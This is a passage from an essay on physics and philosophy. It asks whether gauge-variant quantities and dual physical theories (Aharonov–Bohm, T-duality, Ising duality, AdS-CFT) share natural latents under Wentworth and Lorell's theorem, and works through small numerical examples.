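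Repainting one arrow upside down reverses the signs of both strips. This is a gauge change because it changes the description but not the paper. The product of the signs stays the same, so it is gauge-invariant. The product is also an obvious physical feature of the loop, which is a Möbius strip if the product is −1.

Someone who examines only one strip still has no idea whether the whole loop is a Möbius strip. Writing $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the signs,

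$$H(s_1 s_2 \mid s_1) = H(s_1 s_2 \mid s_2) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

so the product fails the redundancy condition. It fails mediation as well. The two signs start out independent, but once the product is known, either sign reveals the other. The natural latent of these observables is a constant, because they have nothing in common.

The fixed frame matters only to someone who has both strips. With the painted arrows, the two signs together determine the product. Without them, the sign of a single strip has no meaning, and even complete descriptions of both strips leave open how they are glued. *The Metaphysics of Fibre Bundles* (Jacobs 2022) discusses the equivalent problem in physics as separability. A theory is separable if the facts about two regions fix all the facts about the combined region. Redundancy demands far more, since each region would have to fix the quantity by itself.

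### The Aharonov–Bohm effect

Electromagnetism has a measurable loop quantity of this kind. In the experiment that Aharonov and Bohm proposed in 1959, a beam of electrons splits in two, passes on both sides of a solenoid (a long coil of wire) and comes together again on a screen, where it forms an interference pattern of light and dark fringes. A current in the coil produces a magnetic field only inside the coil, where the electrons never go. But the fringes still shift when the current changes.

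The standard explanation uses the vector potential $\mathbf{A}$, which gives the magnetic field as its curl. One can add the gradient of any function $\lambda$ to $\mathbf{A}$ without changing the magnetic field, and that is the gauge freedom. An electron wave of charge $q$ acquires a phase along each path, meaning an advance or delay in its cycle, and the fringes depend on the difference $\Delta$ between the two phases:

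$$\Delta = \frac{q}{\hbar}\left(\int_{\gamma_1} \mathbf{A}\cdot d\mathbf{x} - \int_{\gamma_2} \mathbf{A}\cdot d\mathbf{x}\right) = \frac{q}{\hbar}\oint \mathbf{A}\cdot d\mathbf{x} = \frac{q\,\Phi}{\hbar}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the two paths from source to screen, $\hbar$ is Planck's constant $h$ divided by $2\pi$, and $\Phi$ is the magnetic flux through the solenoid. A gauge change shifts the phase along each path by $q/\hbar$ times the difference in $\lambda$ between screen and source. The paths have the same endpoints, so both phases shift equally and their difference stays the same. If $\Delta$ is 90 degrees, one gauge gives the paths phases of 90 and 0 degrees, and another gives them 45 and −45. Gomes (2025), in *The Aharonov-Bohm effect*, stresses that there is no gauge-invariant account of how much phase builds up along each path. The two phases are like Bob's two potentials,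 and their difference is like the voltage.

An interference pattern looks the same if $\Delta$ changes by 360 degrees, so it determines the flux only modulo the flux quantum $h/q$, which for electrons is about $4.1 \times 10^{-15}$ weber. For example, fluxes of 0.25 and 1.25 quanta give identical fringes.

Now place two detectors downstream of the solenoid and let them take turns. One records where a large number of electrons land, and then the other does the same. Suppose the coil has eight equally likely settings, which give fluxes of 0, ¼, ½ and so on up to 1¾ quanta, and suppose that each detector collects enough electrons to identify the position of the fringes with certainty. (With finitely many electrons this holds only nearly.) Each electron lands independently once the setting is fixed, so the two records are independent given the phase difference. Either record reveals that difference,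 which makes the flux modulo the flux quantum a natural latent worth 2 bits. Here are four latents that Bob might use for the same two detectors, with phases in steps of 45 degrees and a uniformly random gauge:

| Latent $\Lambda$ | Dependence left between the detectors | Bits still needed given one detector |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field along the paths | 2 | 0 |
| Total flux in the solenoid | 0 | 1 |
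| Phase along each path | 0 | 3 |
| Flux modulo the flux quantum | 0 | 0 |

The magnetic field along the paths is always zero, so it does not explain the fringe pattern. The total flux is gauge-invariant but still fails the redundancy condition, because a quarter of a flux quantum produces the same fringe pattern as one and a quarter. The result also depends on the particles' charge. If the second detector used the paired electrons found in superconductors, its flux quantum would be half as large, because each pair has twice the charge of an electron. That detector would reveal only whether the flux was an odd or an even number of quarters of the electron's flux quantum, and that single bit would be the natural latent of the two detectors.

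A total around a loop therefore fails the redundancy condition for the paper strips but passes it in the electron experiment, because the two systems are split into parts differently. Each paper strip covers half of the loop, whereas each detector receives electrons that have gone round both sides of the solenoid.

Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes the fringes move. If the magnetic field does it, the field inside the coil affects electrons that never touch it. If the potential does it, the influence is local, but its details depend on an arbitrary gauge. Some philosophers instead treat the loop totals as the basic quantities. Wallace (2014) argues in *Deflating the Aharonov-Bohm Effect* that the effect requires neither a new kind of non-locality nor a rejection of gauge invariance. He describes the potential and the electron's matter field together. Their joint gauge-invariant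 features are local, although the gauge-invariant features of each field alone are not enough to explain the effect. Jacobs objects that with two matter fields of different charge, there are two equally good ways to do this.

All these rival explanations give a latent that makes the detectors independent, so by the mediator theorem each must determine the flux modulo the flux quantum, and each does. That is a reason to expect physicists on every side of the dispute to share this quantity, but it doesn't help decide between the explanations. The theorem does exclude explanations that use only the field along the paths, and it excludes the shape of the accessible region as an explanation by itself. Gomes notes that the hole in space where the solenoid sits allows different potentials to go with the same zero field outside, but the hole is there whether the current is on or off.

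Because the phase along each path is gauge-variant, there seems to be no fact about where the electrons pick up the phase difference. Jacobs accepts this and compares it to the twin paradox in relativity, in which a travelling twin comes home younger than her sister but there is no fact about when during the trip the age gap arose. Gomes finds the cases different because each twin's clock records a definite time for her own path, while no instrument records a phase for one path alone. He prefers a comparison with carrying an arrow round a loop in curved space. A paper cone, for instance, is flat everywhere except at its tip, but an arrow carried round the tip without being turned comes back pointing in a new direction.

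### Does failing the condition make a quantity unreal?

The decimal digit on the first meter is real, since anyone can read it off the display. The second meter gives no information about it, leaving $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, of uncertainty. The digit therefore fails the redundancy condition by more than Bob's zero does. The twist in the paper loop is real too. Failing the condition shows only that at least one of the chosen observables does not reveal the quantity.

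Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't assume anything about which quantities are real. Bob's pair leaves 3 bits whether his zero is a fiction or a hidden fact about the circuit. Drawing conclusions about reality from gauge freedom requires a further argument, and philosophers of physics disagree about which arguments work.

A common argument holds that if a symmetry of the laws changes a quantity, then nothing in the world corresponds to that quantity. Earman, in *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*, accepts this for gauge symmetries, because otherwise determinism would fail. In electromagnetism, a gauge change can leave the potentials as they are before noon and alter them afterwards. The original and altered histories both obey the equations, so if the potentials were real, even complete information about the morning would not determine the afternoon. The electric and magnetic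 fields have no such problem, since their values at noon fix all their later values. Bob could let his zero jump at noon in the same way, and neither meter would show it.

Earman rejects the argument for other symmetries. Moving a whole system to another place, or setting it in uniform motion, is a symmetry of the laws that leaves determinism intact. Symmetries of this kind also lead to the conservation of energy and momentum, and he doubts that such substantive laws could follow from surplus description. His main counterexample is the electric field, whose value differs between observers in relative motion. An observer can still measure it by holding a small test charge at rest and dividing the force on it by the charge.

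The electric field can also pass the redundancy condition. Two instruments at rest relative to each other in a uniform field record the same value, and their shared state of motion plays the same role as the printed zero. The sign of a magnet can pass as well, although a global symmetry flips it. In an example from Earman, if the fundamental laws work equally well backwards and every symmetry is a sign of surplus description, then it is true that the Second World War came between the First World War and the Korean War, but not that the First World War came earliest. Yet any two history libraries have records of which war came first, so that fact passes the redundancy condition too.

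Earman admits that reformulating a theory can blur his line between gauge and other symmetries. Following the physicist Rafael Sorkin, he rewrites electromagnetism so that the geometry of spacetime becomes a variable that the equations force to be flat. Every smooth rearrangement of spacetime points then counts as a gauge symmetry. The rewritten theory contains an extra field, so it may be a different theory, but a leaner version without that field looks like the original in a slightly different form. The redundancy condition is less sensitive to reformulation, because a change that leaves the joint distribution of the readings the same cannot affect which functions of the readings agree. Unlike Earman's criterion, however, the condition depends on which readings someone chooses.

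Jacobs (2021), in *Symmetries as a Guide to the Structure of Physical Quantities*, agrees that nobody can detect symmetry-variant quantities but denies that they are therefore unreal. He distinguishes three responses to symmetry. Literalists say that symmetry-related descriptions represent different but indistinguishable worlds. Reductionists rewrite the theory using only invariant quantities, such as distances in place of positions. Jacobs defends the third, sophistication, which keeps the variant quantities and holds that symmetry-related descriptions represent the same world. This requires that a value of the potential have no identity apart from its relations to other values. Bob's pairs (0, 2) and (1, 3) would then be two labellings of one real arrangement of potentials.

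Jacobs keeps the variant quantities because he thinks they explain things. In the Aharonov–Bohm effect, the phase factor for a combined loop always equals the product of the phase factors for its component loops. This follows immediately if the factors come from a potential along the paths. Jacobs argues that anyone who takes the loop quantities as basic has to accept the pattern as an enormous coincidence.

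A small version of this uses three paper strips between the same two joints, each with a random sign. Any two strips make a loop, so there are three loops, and the product of the three loop signs is always +1 because each strip's sign appears twice. Suppose three people each examine a different loop. Any two of their results are independent, but together they determine the third. No exact natural latent exists here, because when any two results are independent, only a constant can be determined from each result alone, and a constant does not explain the pattern. The three strip signs do explain it, so they are a mediator, even though they are gauge-variant and repainting one joint would reverse all of them. So a quantity can explain a pattern in the way Jacobs has in mind and still fail the redundancy condition.

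Variant quantities also matter when someone joins two systems together. Jacobs borrows Carlo Rovelli's example of two fleets of spaceships. The distances within each fleet do not determine the distance between the fleets, so a record of positions contains information that two separate lists of distances leave out. Similarly, where Bob sets the zero of potential in an isolated circuit doesn't affect its meter readings, but if he describes two circuits and then connects a voltmeter between them, he can measure the offset between their potentials.

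Gomes also uses gauge fixing to compare different physical situations. Suppose the voltage is 1 and Alice asks what would have been different if it had been 3. Bob always puts the left terminal at zero, so his pair goes from (0, 1) to (0, 3), and he says the right terminal would have been higher. Carol always puts the right terminal at zero, so her pair goes from (7, 0) to (5, 0), and she says the left terminal would have been lower. Their latents are isomorphic and each answer is correct under its own rule, but there is no further fact about which terminal would have changed. Gomes thinks such comparisons need some rule of this kind, and that we can choose between rules for convenience.

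He also warns against tying the comparison to too much physical detail. In general relativity, if someone defines a region of spacetime as the one with a particular curvature, it makes no sense to ask what would have happened if that region had been more curved. Likewise, if Bob defined the right terminal as the point whose potential is 1 volt above the left, he couldn't ask what would happen if the difference were 3 volts.

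## Do dual descriptions share one natural latent?

Two dual descriptions share a natural latent if their dictionary translates each observable separately and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only some well-known dualities meet this condition.

The condition is sufficient because the dictionary then only renames the values of each observable. It pairs each value of Alice's $X_1$ with one value of Bob's first observable, and each value of her $X_2$ with one value of his second. Renaming cannot change which latents are functions of an observable, and it cannot create or remove dependence between the two observables. Any natural latent of Alice's therefore translates into a natural latent of Bob's, and by the uniqueness theorem he has no other, apart from relabellings.

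A dictionary that mixes the observables can lose the natural latent without losing any data, just as Bob's regrouping of Alice's four bits did. Suppose two coins always land the same way up. Alice records both coins, so her natural latent is the shared result. Bob records the first coin and whether the second differs from it. His second entry is always "no", so his natural latent is a constant. (This example and the small models below again follow from the definitions and do not come from a source.)

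### T-duality: a wide circle or a narrow one

In string theory the basic objects are tiny strings, and space has more dimensions than the three we see. Suppose one of the extra dimensions is a circle of radius $R$. A closed string can move around the circle, with a momentum that comes in whole-number units $n$. It can also wrap around the circle $w$ times, as a rubber band wraps around a pipe, which no point particle can do. In units where the string length is 1, De Haro and Cinti give the string's mass as

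$$M^2 = \frac{n^2}{R^2} + w^2R^2 + \text{oscillations}$$

The momentum term shrinks as the circle grows, because longer waves fit around it. The winding term grows, because the string has to stretch further. If we swap $n$ with $w$ and $R$ with $1/R$, the formula stays the same. This is T-duality. Here are the first two terms for a few strings on a circle of radius 2 and on its dual:

| Momentum $n$ | Winding $w$ | $R = 2$ | $R = 1/2$ |
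|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 16.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 16.25 | 5 |

The two columns contain the same numbers in a different order. *Double Field Theory* (2013) points out that measuring masses alone cannot distinguish the two circles. The oscillations don't distinguish them either. Vibrations travel around a string in both directions, and the difference between their two levels must equal $nw$, which the swap leaves unchanged.

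According to *TASI Lectures on D-Branes*, the strings' interactions as well as their masses match on both circles, provided that the dictionary also changes the string coupling $g$, which sets the strength of interactions, to $g/R$. Going from radius 2 to radius 1/2 therefore halves the coupling. The effective strength of interactions in the dimensions that remain visible is $g/\sqrt{R}$, which is then the same for both circles. If Bob changed the radius but not the coupling, he would predict an effective strength twice Alice's, and a scattering experiment could show which of them was right.

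Suppose two laboratories each weigh enough strings to identify the list of masses. Each laboratory's record also contains independent noise, like the last digit on the two voltage meters. The possible lists are those for radii 2, 3, 4 and 5, all equally likely. Alice considers only radii above 1, so her latent is 2, 3, 4 or 5. Bob considers only radii below 1, so his is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5. Either laboratory's record determines both latents, and once we know the list, only independent noise remains. Both radii are therefore natural latents containing 2 bits of information, and each is one divided by the other. Alice and Bob have the same abstraction, even though Alice thinks winding takes more energy than Bob does.

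Carol has no preference and gives all eight radii equal probability. A record tells her that the radius is 2 or 1/2, for example, but not which:

$$H(R \mid X_1) = H(R \mid X_2) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Her radius explains the dependence between the records but fails the redundancy condition. The natural latent in her model is the unordered pair $\{R, 1/R\}$, which still carries 2 bits. She could also use a single number such as $R + 1/R$, which equals 2.5 for both members of the first pair. The leftover bit would disappear only at $R = 1$, where the circle is its own dual.

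Carol's leftover bit behaves exactly like the arbitrary zero of potential in the circuit, because T-duality is part of string theory's gauge freedom. *TASI Lectures on D-Branes* explains that string theory on a circle of radius 1 has an enlarged gauge symmetry that includes the change from $R$ to $1/R$. Alice's rule of using only radii above 1 is therefore a gauge fixing. String theorists derived T-duality in perturbation theory, which expands around weak interactions, but the lectures conclude that it is probably exact, because a consistent theory should not violate a gauge symmetry at any interaction strength. De Haro and Cinti are more cautious, and say that T-duality contains no explicit information about what happens outside perturbation theory.

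Even a more direct measurement may not reveal the true radius. De Haro and Cinti describe a 1989 thought experiment by Brandenberger and Vafa, which suggests that any measurement of the circle's size will return the larger of the two values. That value is a function of the unordered pair, so it passes the redundancy condition. The philosopher Nick Huggett argued from the same thought experiment that the compact dimension is not part of physical space at all. De Haro and Cinti instead say that both duals include the dimension and perhaps give it the same topology, but differ on its size. In the example, both laboratories can still distinguish "2 or 1/2" from "3 or 1/3", so the natural latent contains some information about size, but not enough to tell whether the circle is wide or narrow.

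For strings with loose ends, the duality relates a phase to a position. Suppose there is a constant gauge potential around the circle. As with the solenoid, a gauge change can remove the potential from any small stretch, but a string's end still picks up a phase $\theta$ when it goes all the way round. In the dual description, $\theta$ is instead the angular position on the dual circle of a sheet, called a D-brane, to which the strings' ends are attached. Two phases of 0 and 90 degrees correspond to two sheets a quarter of the way round from each other. The masses of the strings between the sheets depend on the difference between the two phases, and adding the same amount to both phases has no effect.

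Suppose two laboratories measure those masses. Alice explains their readings by a phase difference, and Bob by the distance between the two sheets. A string can run from the first sheet to the second or back, so the masses determine how far apart the sheets are but not which is ahead. If we ignore which is ahead, Alice's phase difference and Bob's distance are isomorphic latents, even though the phase difference comes from a gauge potential and the distance from positions in space.

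### Kramers–Wannier duality: an ordered magnet and a disordered one

The Ising model is a simplified magnet in which every site of a square grid has a spin $s_i$ of +1 (up) or −1 (down). Its energy is

$$H = -J\sum_{\langle ij \rangle} s_i s_j$$

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbours. With $J > 0$, neighbours save energy by pointing the same way. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to $e^{-H/k_BT}$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, so only the ratio $K = J/k_BT$ matters. Heating the magnet lowers $K$.

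In 1941, Kramers and Wannier found that a magnet at coupling $K$ has a dual at another coupling $K^*$, where

$$\sinh 2K \,\sinh 2K^* = 1$$

When one of the two dual magnets is hot, the other is cold. Kramers and Wannier used this to locate the critical temperature, below which the magnet orders itself. If there is only one such temperature, it must be where $K = K^*$, which gives $K \approx 0.441$. At $K = 0.5$ the magnet is ordered, while its dual, at $K^* \approx 0.386$, is disordered.

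These two magnets have very different natural latents. As *The importance of the Ising model* (2012) recounts, physicists have exact results for the model's magnetisation and correlations when there is no external field. At $K = 0.5$ the magnetisation (the average spin) has size

$$\left(1 - \sinh^{-4} 2K\right)^{1/8} \approx 0.91$$

and its sign is equally likely to be up or down. A single spin matches that sign with probability 0.956, which leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty. If we take a block containing nine spins that are far enough apart to be almost independent given the sign, a majority vote among them leaves less than 0.001 bits. So each of two distant blocks reveals the sign. Once we know it, the remaining correlations fade over about two sites, which makes the blocks almost independent. The sign of the magnetisation is an approximate natural latent worth about one bit.

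At $K^* \approx 0.386$ the magnet is disordered and has no overall magnetisation. Correlations fade over about 4.4 sites, and two spins 44 sites apart in the same row share less than two billionths of a bit, compared with 0.58 bits in the ordered magnet. Distant blocks of the disordered magnet share almost no information, so their natural latent is a constant.

Two magnets can be dual and still differ this much because Kramers and Wannier matched their partition functions. A partition function is the sum of $e^{-H/k_BT}$ over all arrangements of the spins, and one can write it in two ways, both involving closed loops.

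In the version suited to low temperatures, a wall separates every two neighbouring spins that point in opposite directions. The walls form closed loops around regions of equal spin. Each unit of wall multiplies an arrangement's weight by $e^{-2K}$, which is 0.368 at $K = 0.5$.

The version suited to high temperatures starts from an identity for each pair of neighbours:

$$e^{K s_i s_j} = \cosh K\,\left(1 + s_i s_j \tanh K\right)$$

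We multiply these factors for all pairs and sum over all arrangements. Any term that contains some spin an odd number of times cancels, because that spin is +1 in half of the arrangements and −1 in the other half. The remaining terms again correspond to closed loops, and each unit of length now contributes a factor of $\tanh K$. The two sums of loops agree if $\tanh K^* = e^{-2K}$, which is another way to write the duality relation. For $K^* \approx 0.386$ the factor is 0.368, as expected.

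The loops look identical, but a loop of domain wall shows where the spins change direction in one arrangement, while a loop in the high-temperature sum appears only after adding up all the arrangements and so does not describe any one of them. *Conformal invariance in the quantum Ising model* (2021) makes this point about a closely related quantum magnet, where the high-temperature description gives another way to write correlations but does not rewrite the probability of each configuration.

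### The duality in a magnet of four spins

The mismatch is easy to check in a magnet with four spins at the corners of a square and a coupling of 0.386 along each side. The dual has one spin for each region that the sides mark out, so it has two spins, one for the inside of the square and one for the outside. Each side gives one bond between them, so the dual has four bonds, each with a coupling of 0.5.

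In both magnets the sum over loops is $1 + 0.368^4 \approx 1.018$, since the only loops are the empty one and the square itself, so the partition functions match apart from a known factor. But the square has 16 arrangements and an entropy of 3.53 bits, while its dual has four arrangements and an entropy of 1.13 bits. Relabelling never changes entropy, so it can't turn one distribution into the other.

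The dictionary also has entries for correlations. Two neighbouring corners of the square have spins whose product averages 0.410. To find the same number in the dual, reverse the sign of one of the four bonds, recompute the partition function and divide it by the original one:

$$\frac{\cosh 2K}{\cosh 4K} = \frac{\cosh 1}{\cosh 2} \approx 0.410$$

Physicists call this kind of change a disorder insertion. *Planar Ising model at criticality* (2017) describes the general method of choosing paths that link the points in pairs and reversing the couplings along them. *Disorder Operators and their Descendants* (2016) states the resulting rule that the correlation between two spins at one coupling equals the correlation between two disorder operators at the dual coupling.

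The ratio of partition functions is also an average over the two dual spins. The averaged quantity is 0.368 when the spins agree, which has probability 0.982, and 2.718 when they disagree, so the average is again 0.410. In the square, the quantity with that average is a product of spins, which is always +1 or −1. The dictionary therefore preserves the average but not the values averaged or their probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires agreement on the whole joint distribution, so it does not apply to the two magnets.

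The split into blocks fails as well. In the large magnet at $K = 0.5$, two distant spins have a correlation of 0.83, the square of the magnetisation. By the dictionary, two distant disorder insertions in the magnet at $K = 0.386$ have the same correlation. De Haro and Cinti call the dual magnetisation a disorder parameter because it is non-zero in the disordered phase. The long-range order of the cold magnet therefore has a counterpart in the hot one, but computing it requires reversing bonds along the whole path between the two insertions. Two distant blocks contain only the ends of that path, so the counterpart of the sign cannot be determined from either block.

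*Topics on abelian spin models and related problems* (2011) explains why ordinary spins cannot replace these insertions. Translating a spin correlation gives a pattern of lines with loose ends, which matches no arrangement of spins on the dual grid because walls between up and down regions cannot end. Physicists therefore have to enlarge the set of arrangements to interpret the pattern. Duality also changes what happens at the edges of a finite magnet. In the small example, the square has free edges, while in the dual the entire outside is a single spin.

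One half of the construction does translate individual arrangements. Suppose Bob records only the walls in Alice's ordered magnet. He can reconstruct the spins, except that he cannot tell an arrangement from the one with every spin reversed. He has lost only one bit, but distant blocks share that bit. The walls in one block are consistent with either sign of the magnetisation, so Bob's natural latent is a constant. His record is like that of the person who recorded one coin and whether the other differed from it, but without the first coin.

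De Haro and Cinti reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They say that a hot magnet and a cold one are clearly not physically equivalent, and suggest this duality as a possible example of duals that cannot describe the same system. The two sides do share a common theory, the Ising model itself, but that theory has to leave the temperature unspecified.

### Quantum dualities and the limit to classical probability

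So far, both agents have had a joint distribution they could agree or disagree about. Many important dualities relate quantum theories, which do not always have one.

Alice and Bob describe the same quantum particle in the two standard ways. Alice uses a wave function of position, and Bob uses a wave function of momentum. A Fourier transform converts each description into the other and preserves the inner products from which physicists calculate probabilities, so Alice and Bob predict the same results for every experiment. De Haro and Cinti treat this uncontroversial equivalence as a simple duality. But quantum mechanics gives separate distributions for the particle's position and momentum, and no joint distribution, because no experiment measures both precisely at once.

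A pair of particles shows what this means for natural latents. Suppose an experimenter can measure each particle's spin vertically or horizontally, but not both ways at once. Physicists can prepare the pair so that two vertical measurements always agree and two horizontal measurements always agree, although each single result is random. The possible experiments then have these natural latents:

| First particle | Second particle | Natural latent of the two records |
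|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Vertical | The shared vertical result, 1 bit |
| Horizontal | Horizontal | The shared horizontal result, 1 bit |
| Vertical | Horizontal | A constant |

Quantum mechanics does not determine whether the shared vertical result is isomorphic to the shared horizontal one, because no run of the experiment yields both. Someone could assume a joint distribution in which each pair of particles carries two independent coin flips, one for each direction. The two latents would then not be isomorphic, but no measurement could test that assumption.

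For other choices of direction, even an invented distribution is impossible. This follows from Bell's theorem, in a version due to Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Suppose a latent $\Lambda$ makes the results independent whichever directions the experimenters choose, and suppose that $\Lambda$ does not depend on their choices. Each experimenter chooses between two directions, and each result is +1 or −1. Given $\Lambda$, let $A$ and $A'$ be the average results for the first particle's two directions, and $B$ and $B'$ those for the second's. All four lie between −1 and 1, so

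$$\left|AB + AB' + A'B - A'B'\right| = \left|A(B+B') + A'(B-B')\right| \le 2$$

Averaging over $\Lambda$ cannot raise this limit. Quantum mechanics predicts $2\sqrt{2}$, about 2.83, for suitable directions, and experiments have confirmed values above 2. Each pair of directions has mediators for its own records, such as the first record, but no single latent of this kind mediates for all four pairs.

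The theorem therefore applies to one experiment at a time. Once the experimenters have chosen what to measure, their records have an ordinary joint distribution, and physicists who use dual theories can agree on it.

The AdS-CFT correspondence, the best-known quantum duality, raises further questions about the split. It is a conjectured duality between a theory of quantum gravity and a quantum field theory without gravity that has one dimension fewer. The gravity theory describes anti-de Sitter (AdS) spacetime, and one can picture the conformal field theory (CFT) as living on the boundary of that spacetime. Both theories are supposed to have the same partition function. The difficulty from the Ising magnet could therefore return, because equal partition functions do not by themselves match each observable on one side with an observable on the other.

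Physicists are working out that part of the dictionary, an effort called bulk reconstruction. De Haro and Cinti describe its central conjecture, that each boundary region has an associated interior region, and the field theory on the boundary region can represent every physical quantity in the interior one. An interior region corresponds to part of a quantum error-correcting code, which stores information in a pattern of correlations, so the dictionary does not match points with points. If Alice splits her data into two interior regions, Bob has to group his boundary data to match, and a split that seems natural to him may not match hers. For the interior of a black hole, the usual dictionary is only approximate, because the approximate theory of gravity there has more states than the exact theory.

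De Haro and Cinti also mention that physicists have used this duality to predict properties of strange metals, materials whose electrons interact so strongly that direct calculation is rarely feasible. Physicists modelled some of these metals with field theories that have gravitational duals, then did the calculations using an electrically charged black hole in AdS spacetime. Experiments have detected some of the predicted properties.

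Suppose Alice uses the field theory and Bob uses the black hole to predict readings at the two ends of a metal sample. If they predict the same joint distribution and each has a latent that explains the dependence between the readings, a natural latent such as the sample's temperature must be a function of each one's latent. In the standard dictionary, the black hole's temperature plays this role for Bob, who doesn't have to believe that a black hole is physically present. De Haro and Cinti leave open whether the gravitational description explains the metal or is only a tool for calculating.

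### One world or two?

Philosophers mostly ask instead whether duals describe the same world. Their answers depend partly on what counts as an observable.

In electric–magnetic duality, for example, Maxwell's equations in empty space and the energy of the field both stay the same if we replace the electric field (divided by the speed of light) with the magnetic field, and the magnetic field with minus the electric one. Suppose a uniform field is either purely electric or purely magnetic and has one of four strengths, with all eight combinations equally likely. Two energy meters each reveal the strength of the field but not its kind, so the natural latent contains 2 bits. If each meter also has a charged bead that is held still and then released, the bead starts to move only if the field is electric. Both records then reveal the kind of field as well, and the natural latent grows to 3 bits.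 With the beads present, exchanging the two fields changes the observables unless electric charges also become magnetic ones.

De Haro and Cinti say that electric and magnetic duals seem at first to describe different situations. But one can imagine a world in which no state is purely electric or purely magnetic, and there the duals would be equivalent. They distinguish an internal interpretation, which includes only the facts that both duals share, from an external one, which also includes facts specific to one dual. On an internal interpretation of T-duality, there is no fact about whether the circle has radius 2 or 1/2, while on an external interpretation there is such a fact, even if nobody can discover it.

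The premises of the natural latent theorem are compatible with both interpretations of T-duality. Alice and Bob can each insist that their radius is the true one, as long as they predict the same records. An external interpretation violates the premises only when the additional facts show up in the data. This happens with the two magnets, because a thermometer can distinguish the hot one from the cold one.

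Le Bihan and Read set out the options in more detail in *Duality and Ontology*. They define a duality as a map between the solutions of two theories that pairs solutions with the same observable content. This definition assumes something close to Wentworth and Lorell's premise that the agents agree on the observables, but not the premises about the split and mediation. It also excludes the two magnets, although physicists call them dual.

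Le Bihan and Read then ask which solutions could be true descriptions of the actual world. If all of them could, the duals are rivals and the evidence cannot decide between them. Another option, which they call discrimination, is to single out one dual as correct, but they think there is usually no good reason to do so. A popular alternative is to interpret only the common core, the mathematical structure that the duals share. Nihilists reject every dual as a description of the world, although some accept the common core. Pluralists hold that the structures of all the duals exist together in one world. Le Bihan and Read admit this view is strange but consider it coherent.

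All of these positions are compatible with the theorem's premises because they concern what lies behind the data. If Alice and Bob believe that their circles belong to rival worlds, they still agree about the masses, so each can compute the other's radius. The theorem doesn't support discrimination either. If Alice declares that only radii above 1 are real, her latent is still isomorphic to Bob's, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer hers.

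For De Haro and Cinti, the common core is a theory in its own right, whereas a natural latent is a single variable. For strings on a circle, the core includes the existence of the compact dimension and the rules for how strings interact, while the natural latent of the two laboratories is just the label identifying the pair of radii they have found. The two magnets have the Ising model as a common core but no common natural latent. Alice and Bob can also share a natural latent, such as the temperature of a gas, without having dual theories.

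De Haro and Cinti would therefore not accept isomorphic latents as proof that two theories say the same thing. They require both a duality and an interpretation on which matching elements of the two theories refer to the same things in the world. They argue that agreement on all observations is too weak to replace such an interpretation. Wentworth and Lorell need less because they conclude only that certain variables determine each other.

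Philosophers also disagree about whether we need an account of the reality behind two observationally indistinguishable descriptions before we may treat them as equivalent. Motivationalists think we do, and interpretationalists think we don't. In *The Epistemology of Equivalence*, Ehrenfels (2025) defends a moderate motivationalism and extends it from symmetries to dual theories. He holds that constructing a common core is crucial, but that the judgement of equivalence can sometimes be secure even if the core does not give a fully coherent picture of the world.

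Ehrenfels's main historical example is Newton's absolute space. Newton's laws still hold if we add the same constant velocity to everything, so no experiment can reveal how fast an object moves through absolute space. Leibniz concluded that only relative distances were real. But he could not turn this into a theory that matched Newton's predictions, and Newton's argument about water in a spinning bucket suggested that relative distances were not enough. The solution, a spacetime with relative velocities but no absolute ones, came centuries later. Ehrenfels warns that if we declare descriptions equivalent without such an account, we are left with a black box that predicts correctly but no longer explains.

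Anyone in Leibniz's day could have made the corresponding argument that the absolute velocity of the whole system fails the redundancy condition for natural latents, because two records of relative motion do not reveal it. This argument would have identified a quantity to do without, but it would not have shown how to write the laws without it. The theorem neither requires nor provides an account of the shared reality. An interpretationalist can use it immediately, while a motivationalist would treat isomorphic latents as a reason to look for a common theory.

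String theorists hope that T-duality and other dualities point towards a deeper theory, M-theory, whose basic structure may be quite unlike strings on circles. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists can make their concepts compatible with future theories by using natural latents. The theorem implies that if M-theory reproduces the joint distribution of the two laboratories' records and explains the dependence between them, its variables must determine the unordered pair of radii, even if the theory contains no circles.

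## What can isomorphic latents still differ in?

Isomorphic latents always distinguish the same cases. They can still disagree about how far apart those cases are, what order they come in and what simple laws connect them. A future theory of strings could therefore satisfy the theorem by storing the pair of radii as an arbitrary serial number. (The calculations below, like the earlier ones, follow from the definitions and textbook physics unless a source is named.)

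### Three records of one temperature

Suppose a thermostat holds a gas at one of 100 equally likely temperatures, from 200 to 299 kelvin in whole steps. Two distant chunks of the gas are each large enough that the setting can be inferred from either one, so the setting is a natural latent, and it contains 6.64 bits of information. Alice records the temperature $T$. Bob records $1/T$. Carol subtracts 200 from the temperature, multiplies by 37 and keeps the last two digits. Since 37 and 100 share no factor greater than 1, each temperature gets its own index from 0 to 99, and all three latents are isomorphic.

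| Setting | Alice, $T$ | Bob, $1/T$ | Carol, index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 K | 200 | 0.00500 | 0 |
| 240 K | 240 | 0.00417 | 80 |
| 273 K | 273 | 0.00366 | 1 |
| 280 K | 280 | 0.00357 | 60 |

For Alice, the step from 200 to 201 kelvin is the same size as the step from 298 to 299. For Bob, the first step is 2.2 times as large as the second, and his numbers increase as the temperature falls. Carol's index puts 200 kelvin next to 273.

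The laws change form too. If we mix equal amounts of an ideal gas at 200 and 280 kelvin, the mixture settles at 240, which Alice gets by averaging. Bob would predict 233 kelvin if he averaged his two numbers, so he needs a different formula. His number is more convenient in the factor $e^{-E/k_BT}$ that set the probabilities in the Ising magnet, because the exponent is proportional to it. Carol has to combine 0 and 60 into 80, which is easiest if she converts back to kelvin first.

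If Alice and Carol each drop the last digit, Alice's "27-something" covers 270 to 279 kelvin, while Carol's lowest group, indices 0 to 9, contains ten temperatures scattered between 200 and 292 kelvin. Both roundings lose 3.32 bits and leave 3.32 bits of dependence between the chunks, so they are equally good in terms of information. But the pressure can be predicted to within 2 percent from Alice's rounded number, while a prediction from Carol's may be off by more than 20 percent. Bob's case is milder. If he sorts his values into ten intervals of equal width, the coldest interval contains 7 settings and the hottest 15, so his rounded latent and Alice's are no longer isomorphic, even though the originals were.

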